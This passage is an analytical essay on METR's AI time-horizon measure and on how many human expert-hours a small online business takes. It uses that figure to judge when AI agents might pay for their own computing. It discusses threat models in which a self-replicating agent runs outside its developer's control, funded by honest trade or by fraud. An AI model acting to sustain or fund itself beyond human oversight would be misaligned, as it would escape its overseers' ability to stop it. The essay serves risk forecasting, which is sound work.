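# The human time needed to start and run a small online business, as a measure of whether AI agents could fund themselves

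## Measuring AI by how long a task takes a person

The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the same work. A model that succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert one hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour. The measure dates from 2025 and soon became one of the most widely quoted in the field, partly because people have a sense of how much work fits in an hour or a week.

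Anyone who uses the time horizon to think about risk needs to know which task lengths matter. One proposed warning threshold is the time it takes a person to start a business. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, to work through a job step by step with little supervision. An agent that could start a business and earn more than its own running costs would no longer need anyone to pay for it. Whether the time horizon can warn of such an agent depends on how many hours a business takes a competent person, and on whether those hours reflect what makes a business hard.

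### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which uses human working time as a common unit for comparing AI models. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, lack such a unit, and the best models now get nearly every question right on a new one within a few years at most. No single benchmark could therefore compare GPT-2, a model from 2019, with its successors of 2025.

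The original set contained 170 tasks, nearly all in software and research. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds. Most of the others take a minute to thirty hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every task, so no one has to judge the answers.

METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, for example, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timed attempts and estimated the length themselves. The resulting unit can be called an expert-hour, an hour of work by someone who already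 has the skills the task needs.

Each model, fitted out as an agent, next tried every task about eight times, and each try counted as a success or a failure. On the longer tasks, success meant reaching the score that the human testers had aimed for or had typically reached. The last step was to fit a curve of success against length:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and p is the chance that the agent completes it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

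The example below uses five tasks and their human times from the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The agent and its results are invented.

| Task | Time a person needs | Successes in 8 tries (invented) | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds | 8 | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 8 | 99% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 7 | 88% |
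| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 4 | 53% |
| Rewrite a trading simulation to run thirty times faster | 8 hours | 1 | 11% |

The best-fitting curve has h at about 62 minutes and β at about 1.05. None of the five tasks takes 62 minutes; the horizon is a point on the curve, which is fitted to all forty tries. The same curve passes 80% at about 16 minutes, which is this agent's 80% time horizon. For the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. With β close to 1, doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success. Extended to a 167-hour task, the curve gives the agent about a 1 in 200 chance of success, but this estimate is not very reliable because the task is so much longer than any used to fit the curve.

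Both inputs to the fit can be disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons without assuming a straight-line relation between log time and difficulty, and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47% but have little effect on how fast they grow.

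That growth made the measure famous. GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the best available model doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and they trusted this rate more than the figure for any one model. Growth has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

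### Task length is not running time

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The most common misreading, which METR rejects on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that the model can work alone for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. A January 2026 note from METR, written by a main author of the 2025 paper, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Running a web shop for a month therefore does not show that an agent has a month-long horizon.

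METR also defines a single task strictly. It counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. A business involves both kinds of work. Answering the day's customer emails resembles the maths problems, while finding out why a product does not sell is much closer to the debugging.

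How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR defines its two-hour tasks by what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Someone who has already run three online shops would presumably open a fourth in a fraction of the hours that an equally able newcomer needs, so an estimate of how long the job takes has to specify the person's experience.

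An agent can succeed reliably on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the same pattern holds for businesses, an agent with a long enough horizon might succeed reliably with one type of business and never with another.

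### Where the one-month mark came from

The link between business and a length of time is older than METR's measure. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought a single yes-or-no threshold was becoming less useful as systems approached it, so he suggested comparing them with people who have limited time. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t.

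Ngo gave examples for each length of time. A 1-second AGI would have to beat people at answering trivia and recognising whether a sentence is grammatical, and a 1-minute AGI at tasks such as looking up facts or answering questions about a short text. The 1-hour examples included sitting exams, writing short articles and running errands online. A 1-day AGI would have to be better than people at negotiating business deals and developing new apps. A 1-month AGI would have to carry out medium-term plans coherently, such as founding a startup, and Ngo put supervising large projects, writing very large programs and making new scientific discoveries at the same level. He expected a 1-year AGI to beat people at practically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

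This scheme limits only the human's time. The AI can run for any length of time and in any number of copies, because Ngo expected that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. He chose experts for the comparison because most laypeople have hardly any practice at most tasks. He also thought that length itself is an obstacle for AI, because staying coherent over time is hard even for people, long episodes carry a model further from its training data, and training on long tasks takes more computing power and time.

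Ngo did not time any founders. He used the startup as an example of a plan that takes about a month of sustained thought, and readers who have watched someone found a company may well think a month is too short. He also set a high standard for success, since the system has to do the job better than most experts would, which takes much more than registering a company and starting to trade.

METR took up the one-month mark two years later. Kwa and colleagues wanted to forecast when AI systems might be able to produce large economic value, or take catastrophic actions, without human help. They chose a threshold of one working month, about 167 hours, counting only working time because people cannot work around the clock. Citing Ngo, they wrote that a 1-month AGI would necessarily outdo people at tasks such as writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They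 also argued that a new employee begins to be worth the salary after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as an employee does, and then do work that depends on knowing it. They forecast that AI would reach this horizon in mid-2029, with a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 in their introduction but mid-2028 to mid-2030 in their discussion.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast was narrower than what Ngo described. They had tested models only on software and research tasks, and a footnote specifies that they were predicting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not 1-month AGI. They thought the first might still bring much of the second, because AI performance in different areas had tended to rise together. That is a reasonable guess, but a founder's month includes a lot of work other than programming. A business would certainly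 need to use a computer by looking at the screen, and METR has put horizons for that at 40 to 100 times lower than for software tasks. The two measures also set very different standards, since a one-month software horizon requires a 50% success rate on programming jobs of that length, while 1-month AGI requires doing better than experts on most cognitive tasks.

### A startup and a small online business

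An agent looking for an income would not need a startup. A startup is usually a company that aims to grow fast, often with several founders and investors' money. A small online business may be one person selling spreadsheet templates, a paid newsletter or a modest app, and it succeeds if it brings in somewhat more than it costs. Ngo's scale has no entry for such a business. His one-day examples include developing an app and his one-month examples include founding a startup. A small online business seems to fall between them, so it could take anywhere from one working day to 167 hours.

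No published figure seems to settle how long a person needs to start and run a small online business. METR hired competent people to do its programming tasks and recorded their hours, but its tasks don't include starting or running a business, and nobody appears to have done a similar study of one. The available evidence comes from founders' own accounts and from surveys, and these mostly measure other things.

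Without the missing figure, we can't tell whether a 167-hour mark would give its warning early or late. If a modest online business takes 40 expert-hours, the mark is about four times too long. That is two doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months the warning would come about seven months late. According to the report about GPT-6 Astra, the best models have already reached roughly 40-hour tasks, at least in the sort of work that METR tests. If the business takes 400 hours, the warning would come early.

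Income matters for risk because computing costs money. Kwa and colleagues count self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the dangerous things a sufficiently capable AI could do. A copy running outside its developer's control would need somebody to pay for its servers, and would ordinarily stop when the payments did. A self-funding agent, one whose own earnings cover its costs, would not have that limit, and neither would one that steals. Self-funding is still far short of what the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could maintain and extend their whole physical base without human labour. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she said that AIs would seem to need self-sufficiency to cause full human extinction. She expects that milestone to come fairly late, and thinks weaker ones will be more directly relevant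 for policymaking. Self-funding could be one of the weaker ones, although the example Cotra gave was the number of people a given population of AIs would still need.

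## What it means for an AI agent to pay its own way

Whether an agent's earnings cover its running costs depends on which costs count, over what period, and what people supply for free. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the break-even condition as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over all the ways that period could go. The right-hand side is the agent's operating cost over the same period:

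- C_inf is inference, the cost of running the language model. Companies charge for it by the token, a piece of text about four characters long.
- C_tool is the cost of outside services that the agent uses, such as paid web search.
- C_cloud is the rent for a computer and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of moving money. Qu and colleagues mean the fees on cryptocurrency payments, but a shop that takes cards loses a share of each sale to its payment company in much the same way.
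- C_retry is the money wasted on attempts that fail. A real bill already has these attempts inside its inference and tool charges, so anyone working from a bill should not add them again.

A self-funding agent has to pay for its model and also cover the other costs of its business, including advertising, stock, refunds and tax. A shop that can't pay its refunds, for example, will soon close.

An agent can meet this condition and still run out of money, because the condition concerns expected revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent pays $400 at the start of each month and then earns either $1,000 or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected revenue is $500 a month, which is more than its costs. But if it starts with $800, there is a one in four chance that it earns nothing in its first two months and can't pay for the third. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such an agent to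 keep reserves.

### From a first sale to self-sufficiency

A first sale doesn't show that an agent can support itself, because its revenue has to be compared with its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or about ten cents a post. Ten cents buys 10,000 tokens of output from a model that charges $10 per million, which is enough to write a post but leaves nothing for reading, hosting or fees. The venture may well have made money, but we can't tell from its revenue alone.

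Covering costs for a month is better evidence, but one good month can be misleading. Suppose an agent with costs of $500 a month sells 100 annual subscriptions at $20 each in its first month. It takes in $2,000 and looks very profitable, but if nobody else buys, the money runs out after four months and the agent still owes its customers eight months of service.

A year is long enough for most of these effects to even out, but also for the agent's suppliers to change their terms. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November 2026, and at twice that afterwards. A business that just broke even on that model in November would lose money in December if nothing else changed. Companies also withdraw old models. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic will retire Claude Fable 5.2, released in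 November 2026, no earlier than November 2027, so an agent that runs for much longer than a year may have to move to a new model and check that everything still works.

An agent counts as self-funding over that year only if nobody tops up its account, pays its model bill or does unpaid work for it. Such an agent would be independent of any one sponsor but would still depend completely on human labour.

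An AI agent that pays its own way would still depend on people, so it would not be self-sufficient in Ajeya Cotra's sense. Her test, set out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, is whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to keep power stations running, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings. A self-funding agent buys all of this work from people. Its rent indirectly pays tiny amounts to the technicians, miners and electricians behind the data centre, and if they all died, its money would be worthless. In another Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra pointed out that removing humans from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero.

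People who give dates for the two milestones are therefore forecasting different things. In the Asterisk interview, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty. They disagreed about how good robots' hands are, how often robots break down, and whether AI systems could learn the unwritten knowledge of chip-factory workers. None of that affects whether an agent can sell enough spreadsheet templates to pay for its hosting. When Cotra first defined self-sufficiency, she gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, could not yet do.

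### What people supply for free

People who test AI agents in business usually give them resources to start with. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents, each using a different model, had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. People had set up each agent with $300 in a bank account, an account with the payment company Stripe, an email address and its own computer. The agents found no paying customers.

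The most valuable thing the agents got for free was the model. Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs experiments with AI agents, spent about $2,800 on model calls, or $400 per agent, which is more than the $300 in cash each agent started with. If each agent had paid for its model calls from that cash, the money would have lasted about 54 hours.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial by the same company, in which a single agent received even more. It took over a finished iPhone app that already had 61 users, along with $350 and unlimited use of the model. The founder of a patients' forum also agreed to post about the app on the agent's behalf. Human founders get favours too, but one favour is little evidence of what the business could do every month.

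Starting capital is the easier gift to include in the agent's costs, because the agent can pay it back. Returning $300 over a year adds $25 a month. An account in a person's name is harder to put a price on. Qu and colleagues note that agents have no legal identity of their own and so have trouble using ordinary banks. They suggest that an agent could hold cryptocurrency instead, since some sellers of model access and computing already accept it. That may let the agent pay its own bills, but most customers of a small online shop expect to pay by card, so the shop needs an account with a payment company. The person who opened that account remains answerable for refunds and tax, and can close it at any time.

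People's time can also cost more than the computing. If somebody spends an hour a week on identity checks and complaints, and their time is worth $50 an hour, the agent receives about $217 of labour a month. An agent that uses a cheap model might spend less than that on everything else.

### What a month costs

In the 72-hour trial, model calls cost $400 per agent, or $133 a day. At that rate, they would cost about $4,000 per agent over a 30-day month. The seven agents also spent a total of $360 on purchases, which comes to about $510 a month each, though part of that was probably one-off setup spending.

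The $4,000 reflects August 2026 prices and agents that were idle most of the time. To work out what the same activity would cost on today's models, we need its token count. Bottleneck Labs counted 274 million input tokens (text the models read) and 7.2 million output tokens (text they wrote). Those counts look too low for the bill, because they imply about $10 per million tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the seven models, cost only $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

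The likely explanation is caching. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so model companies store text they have already processed and charge much less to read it again. The agent read about 284,000 tokens per action in the earlier trial, but the published count for the later one comes to only 10,000 per action, which suggests that the count leaves out text read from the cache.

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that 90 to 100% of what coding agents read comes from the cache. At 90%, the seven agents would have read about 2.5 billion cached tokens in addition to the 274 million. The total cost at GPT-5.6 Sol's August prices would be about $2,820, very close to the recorded bill. The match is partly luck, since the other six models had different prices, but it makes this mix of tokens a reasonable basis for comparing models.

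On that basis, one agent uses about 390 million tokens of new input, 3.5 billion of cached input and 10 million of output a month. The table multiplies those amounts by list prices. The price of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Woolf, the prices of the Claude models from Anthropic's *Pricing* page, and the prices of OpenAI's newest models from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (new input / cached input / output) | One agent's monthly model bill |
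|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $4,030 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $4,950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $0.20 / $40 | $4,250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $0.20 / $20 | $2,480 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $1,240 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $80 |

These figures leave out the extra charge for storing text in the cache, which would add as much as a fifth. The Haiku figure could be five times as high, because Anthropic charges five times as much for requests longer than 100,000 tokens, and requests in this reconstruction average about that length.

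Price cuts since August have reduced the bill by more than two thirds for an agent that uses a mid-priced model. The bill has also fallen for an agent that always uses a top model. Claude Fable 5, a top model in August, would have cost about $7,950 a month at the prices Woolf lists, compared with $4,250 for Fable 5.2 now. The top models still cost three to four times as much as the mid-priced ones, so the choice of model could decide whether a business breaks even, if the cheaper model can do the work.

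*Startup Sapiom routes clients' AI to lowest-cost tokens* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Polsia, a startup with no employees that uses agents to help run other businesses. Polsia projected revenue of $10 million a year, or about $830,000 a month, while spending $1.2 million a month on Anthropic's models. Another startup, Sapiom, cut that spending to about $100,000 a month by sending each request to the cheapest suitable model. The savings figure comes from Sapiom's founder, who has a commercial interest in the claim. If it is roughly right, the change took Polsia from a heavy loss on model use alone to a large surplus. However, Polsia's human founder hired Sapiom, and a self-funding agent would have to notice the problem and fix it itself.

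### Working fewer hours

An agent makes no model calls while it waits, so its bill depends on how long it works. The earlier trial gives a rough hourly rate, because the agent was meant to work for 24 hours without a break. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, of which $99.50 was cash. The remaining $350 or so was presumably model use, or about $14.50 an hour.

That agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol costs 20 to 40% as much, depending on the kind of token, so the same hour would now cost $2.90 to $5.80. Working around the clock would cost $2,100 to $4,200 a month. Two hours a day, which might be enough to answer customers and fix faults once a shop is running, would cost $170 to $350 a month.

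Other published hourly figures are far lower. Qu and colleagues mention a reported running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper model. Anthropic's example of an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 comes to $0.58, but it assumes that the model reads 50,000 tokens, while the agent in the earlier trial read over 13 million in an average hour. An agent that reread less of its history could presumably cost much less to run.

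The remaining terms in the formula are small by comparison. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour an agent runs on its servers, or at most $58 a month. Both Anthropic and OpenAI charge $10 for 1,000 web searches, so 100 searches a day would cost $30 a month. These costs matter mainly to an agent on a very cheap model, which could pay more for hosting than for using the model.

### How much revenue is modest

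An agent needs enough revenue to cover the total of these costs. If it works as much as the agents in the 72-hour trial, uses a mid-priced model and keeps buying things at the same rate, it needs about $1,840 a month. If it uses Claude Fable 5.2 instead, it needs about $4,850. An agent that works two hours a day on the mid-priced model and spends nothing on advertising could cover its costs with $200 to $400 a month.

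For this agent, then, modest revenue means between a few hundred dollars and about $2,000 a month, after refunds and payment fees. The lower end assumes that the business already exists and that customers find it without paid advertising. These figures exclude the cost of launching and any money the agent sets aside for bad months.

An AI agent that has to pay its own way faces a different bar from a person. Someone who earns $300 a month from a shop they run in the evenings can call it a success, because the business doesn't have to pay for their time, whereas an agent has to pay for every hour it works. But a full-time founder needs a living wage, and an agent on a mid-priced model could keep going on much less.

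## What counts as starting and running a small online business

An AI agent that covers its own costs needs a business that earns between a few hundred dollars and about $2,000 a month. To time a person building one, a researcher has to decide which work counts, when it ends and who does it. One workable test would be for a competent person with no existing customers, working alone and without AI tools, to start an online business whose revenue then covers its running costs over six months. Changing any of these conditions changes the time required, sometimes severalfold.

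Official definitions of a business vary. The National Research Council's *What Is a Business?* (2007), a chapter on how American statistical agencies count firms, lists a trader on eBay among the hard cases. One government household survey counts a business once its owner has handed out cards or leaflets. The US Census Bureau leaves out most firms without employees unless they take in at least $1,000 a year, or about $83 a month, which is well short of those few hundred dollars.

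### The work and the waiting

O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search*, part of the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the tasks of online merchants as preparing business strategies, buying merchandise, managing inventory, marketing, shipping orders and balancing the accounts. Peirce College's *Online Merchants* also includes uploading photos and video to the shop. These are the tasks of running an existing shop. A founder also has to decide what to sell, build the shop and reach people who have never heard of it.

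| Step | Work or waiting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an offer | Mostly work, with some waiting if the founder tests demand | Before launch, and again if sales disappoint |
| Making the product or shop | Work | Before launch |
| Registration, bank and payment accounts | Mostly waiting | Usually before launch |
| Finding the first customers | Work, then waiting for replies | Before and after launch |
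| Delivery | Almost nothing for a download; packing and posting for goods | After each order |
| Customer support | Work, in short bursts | Every week |
| Bookkeeping and tax | Work | Monthly and at the end of the year |

Much of the official advice on starting a business is about paperwork. Lumen Learning's *How to Start a Business* reproduces a ten-step guide from the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which begins with market research and a business plan and goes on to funding, location, legal structure, name, registration, tax numbers and licences. Making the product is not among the steps. *Start-up Actions and Outcomes* (Reynolds, 2016) pooled surveys that followed 2,500 attempts to start a business in four countries. Founders who promoted the business, set up its infrastructure and got production going were more likely to reach a profit, while those who wrote business plans tended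 to give up sooner. Founders with a good idea may be keener to promote it, so the promotion may not have caused the profit. Still, a timing study that followed the official steps would miss much of the work that seems to matter.

Registration has the clearest figures, and nearly all of the time it takes is waiting. According to the UK government's guide, *Set up a private limited company*, registering online costs £100 and usually takes no more than 24 hours, while a postal application takes 8 to 10 days. Quality Company Formations, a firm that sells registration services, estimates in *Choose a Company Name* that the form takes 5 to 10 minutes for someone who has the details ready. Opening a bank account takes between a few minutes and five days, according to the firm's *Set Up a Limited Company in 4 Easy Steps*. A founder might therefore do ten minutes of work and wait six days. The firm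 has a reason to make the process sound quick, and collecting the details also takes time, but even two hours of work would be only 5% of a 40-hour launch. The payment company will usually check the seller's identity too, which again involves more waiting than work.

Expert-hours leave out the six days, and they also don't show whether an agent could complete every step. A director may have to verify their identity before registering a British company. A person can do that online and only once, so it adds almost nothing to the total, but it could stop an agent altogether because an agent has no legal identity to verify.

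Finding the first customers is much harder to time. A founder can write to fifty bloggers in an afternoon and then wait two weeks for answers. Waiting doesn't count as work, but rewriting the shop's front page in the meantime does. The simplest rule is to count the hours the person spends working on the business, whether or not the work turns out to be useful. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the time horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, used active time in this way for its human testers.

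Weekly upkeep is easy to underestimate because some of the work comes up rarely. The SBA's *Business guide* includes cybersecurity, fraud, emergencies and legal compliance among the jobs of managing a business. In most weeks a small shop would spend no time on any of them, but one stolen password could take more hours than a month of ordinary emails. A founder who reports a typical week will therefore underestimate the average.

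### When the business counts as started

Legal registration is a poor marker of when a business has started. The National Research Council points out that many legal entities never become operating businesses, and that many businesses operate for some time before they become legal entities, especially when people work for themselves. The day the shop can take its first order is a better marker. Founders can reach it through their own work, whatever customers do, so launch hours (the expert-hours up to that day) are fairly easy to measure. However, this marker doesn't distinguish a good shop from one that nobody will ever visit.

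A first sale at least involves another person. *New Firm Gestation* covered almost 3,200 new firms in Minnesota and Pennsylvania in the 1980s and tracked four events: the founder's personal commitment, the first hiring, the first financing and the first sales. Firms reported these in every possible order, and some never reported all four. The study concluded that first sales may be a suitable birth date for most research. Gestation took one month in a fifth of the firms and up to ten years in others, but nine in ten took three years or less. These are calendar times for all sorts of firms, so they give little idea of the hours of work a one-person web shop takes. A first sale can also come from a relative, and one sale rarely covers a month's costs.

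Surveys of entrepreneurs use a stricter test. *Approaching the PSED* (Shaver, Davis and colleagues) describes two surveys that followed Americans who were trying to start businesses. The second survey screened out anyone whose business already earned enough to cover its expenses, including the owners' pay. The first no longer counted a business as being organised once it had more than 90 days of positive cash flow, and the researchers recommend dropping six people whose firms had already passed that point. The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, an international survey, also uses three months, counted from when payments began.

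For comparison with an agent, the cost of running the agent is a better standard than the owners' pay. The test could require the person's shop to have at least $400 a month left after refunds, fees, stock and advertising, which is enough to run an agent for two hours a day on a mid-priced model.

One good month can mislead, so the test of whether a business is up and running should cover a longer period. *From Becoming to Being*, part of a project that tracked Canadian founders over four years, gives two criteria for a new firm: it must be newly operational and it must be sustainable. Three months would provide some evidence that a business is sustainable, but six would give the first burst of interest more time to fade and unhappy customers more time to ask for refunds. The six-month test should use total revenue and running costs for the whole period, so that a sound business does not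 fail because of one bad month, and should count subscription revenue month by month as the shop delivers the service.

A drawback of the longer line is that testing an agent would take six months. At the reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would roughly triple in that time. The hours a person needs without AI tools do not go out of date in the same way, so it makes sense to measure those first.

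Whatever the period, revenue counts only if it comes from honest sales to willing customers, after refunds. This excludes purchases by the founder's friends, sales that rest on false claims, and money the founder moves between accounts. A sale on the last day should count only once the customer can no longer return the goods. For an AI agent, this rule is stricter than the risk requires, because an agent that lives off fraud also needs no sponsor. Fraud might take fewer hours than running an honest shop, so a dishonest agent could fund itself before reaching a warning threshold based on honest trade.

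### Adding up the hours

After launch, the business needs upkeep hours, the expert-hours a week that keep it earning. The total depends on how long the business has to last:

total hours = launch hours + upkeep hours per week × weeks

An invented shop that sells spreadsheet templates takes 40 hours to launch and 5 hours a week to maintain. The total human time is 40 hours on the day it opens, 170 hours after six months (26 weeks) and 300 hours after a year. The total therefore ranges from one working week to nearly two working months, depending on when the count stops. These figures assume that the shop covers its costs from the start. If it took two months to break even, and the count included six months at break-even, the count would end about 35 weeks after launch, at 215 hours.

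Upkeep takes 130 of the 170 hours. If the upkeep figure is off by two hours a week, the six-month total changes by 52 hours, more than the whole launch takes. The weekly figure therefore matters more than the launch figure, although people tend to remember and write about the launch.

The formula describes a business that works, and most attempts never reach a profit. Suppose that one attempt in four succeeds, and that a failed attempt costs 60 hours: the 40-hour launch and four weeks of upkeep before the founder gives up. On average, one success takes four attempts, three of which fail. The expected total at six months is then

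3 × 60 + 170 = 350 hours

More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, a founder can expect (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. The hours vary widely around the average. A quarter of these founders would succeed the first time, in 170 hours, while nearly a third would need at least five attempts and 410 hours or more. The calculation also assumes that founders learn nothing from failing and never give up for good. The value of p also depends on what counts as success. If it means only opening a shop, almost any competent person can do it, so failures add very little to the 40 hours needed to launch.

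The time spent on a failed attempt matters nearly as much as the chance of failure. If an afternoon of market research and a few test adverts exposed a bad idea after 20 hours instead of 60, the expected total would fall from 350 hours to 230. Exposing bad ideas sooner may be the main benefit of business planning, which Reynolds links to quicker decisions to abandon a venture.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take. On one of its task sets, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They reasoned that many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving to another task. They acknowledged that the rule makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the attempts at such tasks succeeded. The alternative, according to METR,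 is to treat a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours.

Neither approach suits a business very well. Founders often fail because too few people want what they sell, and an agent with the same offer would face the same customers, so those failures shouldn't be ignored. But if a shop closes after 60 hours of work, that doesn't mean the job takes longer than 60 hours, because another 200 hours might not have sold any templates.

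It is better to report both totals. The 170 hours are the length of the successful project and the closest match to METR's task lengths. The 350 hours are the work needed for one success, including the failed attempts. An agent's copies could make the four attempts at the same time, so the agent would need the ability to handle a project of up to 170 hours and enough money to pay for all four attempts. Even 170 hours may overstate the task's length in METR's sense, since much of the upkeep consists of separate short jobs.

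Two defensible ways of counting the hours for the same invented shop give 40 and 350. These totals are just over three doublings apart, so the choice between them moves the warning date by about eleven months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

### Whom to time

Someone who starts and runs a small online business needs to build a web page, write, sell and keep accounts, and few people are expert at all of these. If they hire a designer for ten hours, those ten hours count toward the total human time.

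The hours counted will be misleadingly low for someone who already has an audience. A writer with 10,000 newsletter subscribers may sell a guide on the day it comes out because the work of finding customers happened earlier. If the newsletter took 500 hours to build and the writer sells five products to its readers, 100 of those hours should count toward each product. That could be more time than the guide itself took.

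Experienced sellers have a similar but less obvious advantage. They have suppliers, old designs to reuse and some sense of what sells, which should save hours. Reynolds found that experience with other start-ups had only a modest effect on whether a venture reached a profit, but this finding doesn't cover the hours spent. A practised seller might fail nearly as often as a newcomer but spend less time on each failure.

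The best match for an agent is probably a skilled beginner, someone who can do each part of the job competently but has never run a shop and has no customers, contacts or reputation. This is close to the new hire or freelancer METR has in mind for its tasks. The match isn't exact, because a language model has read far more about selling than any beginner but can't call a friend in the trade.

Somebody has to record the hours as they happen, whoever the person is. Even METR has trouble doing this for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such estimate, for a task that no timed tester ever completed. The estimate was based mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor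 had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor trusted the tester but distrusted this payment arrangement. Founders who describe their own launches also have incentives, and they usually rely on memory.

The last choice is whether the person may use AI tools, and studies differ. Kwa and colleagues threw out attempts in which testers broke the rules by using AI tools. On the eight-hour machine-learning problems, however, testers had AI tools, which may have raised the human scores that the models had to match. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents, let people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours.

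The hours to compare with a model's time horizon are the ones a person needs without AI, although this is artificial for a business now that a founder can have an assistant write the product descriptions and much of the code. If the person uses AI, the measured hours shrink every time the models improve. For example, if a launch takes 40 hours without AI and 10 hours with it, a model with a 10-hour time horizon would appear to be ready for it, even though the job is no easier for an agent working alone. Founders' accounts from before about 2023 come closest to measuring the hours needed without AI, although some of the platforms they describe have changed since. Recent accounts will tend to make the job look shorter than it is.

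## How many hours founders put into new businesses

No one seems to have timed founders as they worked, so the best figures come from asking people partway through starting a business how many hours they have spent on it. Among Americans interviewed around 1998 who were starting a business alone, the median was 455 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work. One in ten had spent 16 hours or less, and another one in ten 3,000 or more. Their businesses ranged from restaurants to small factories, and many had not yet sold anything, so the figure for a small online shop could be quite different.

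### Finding people who are still trying

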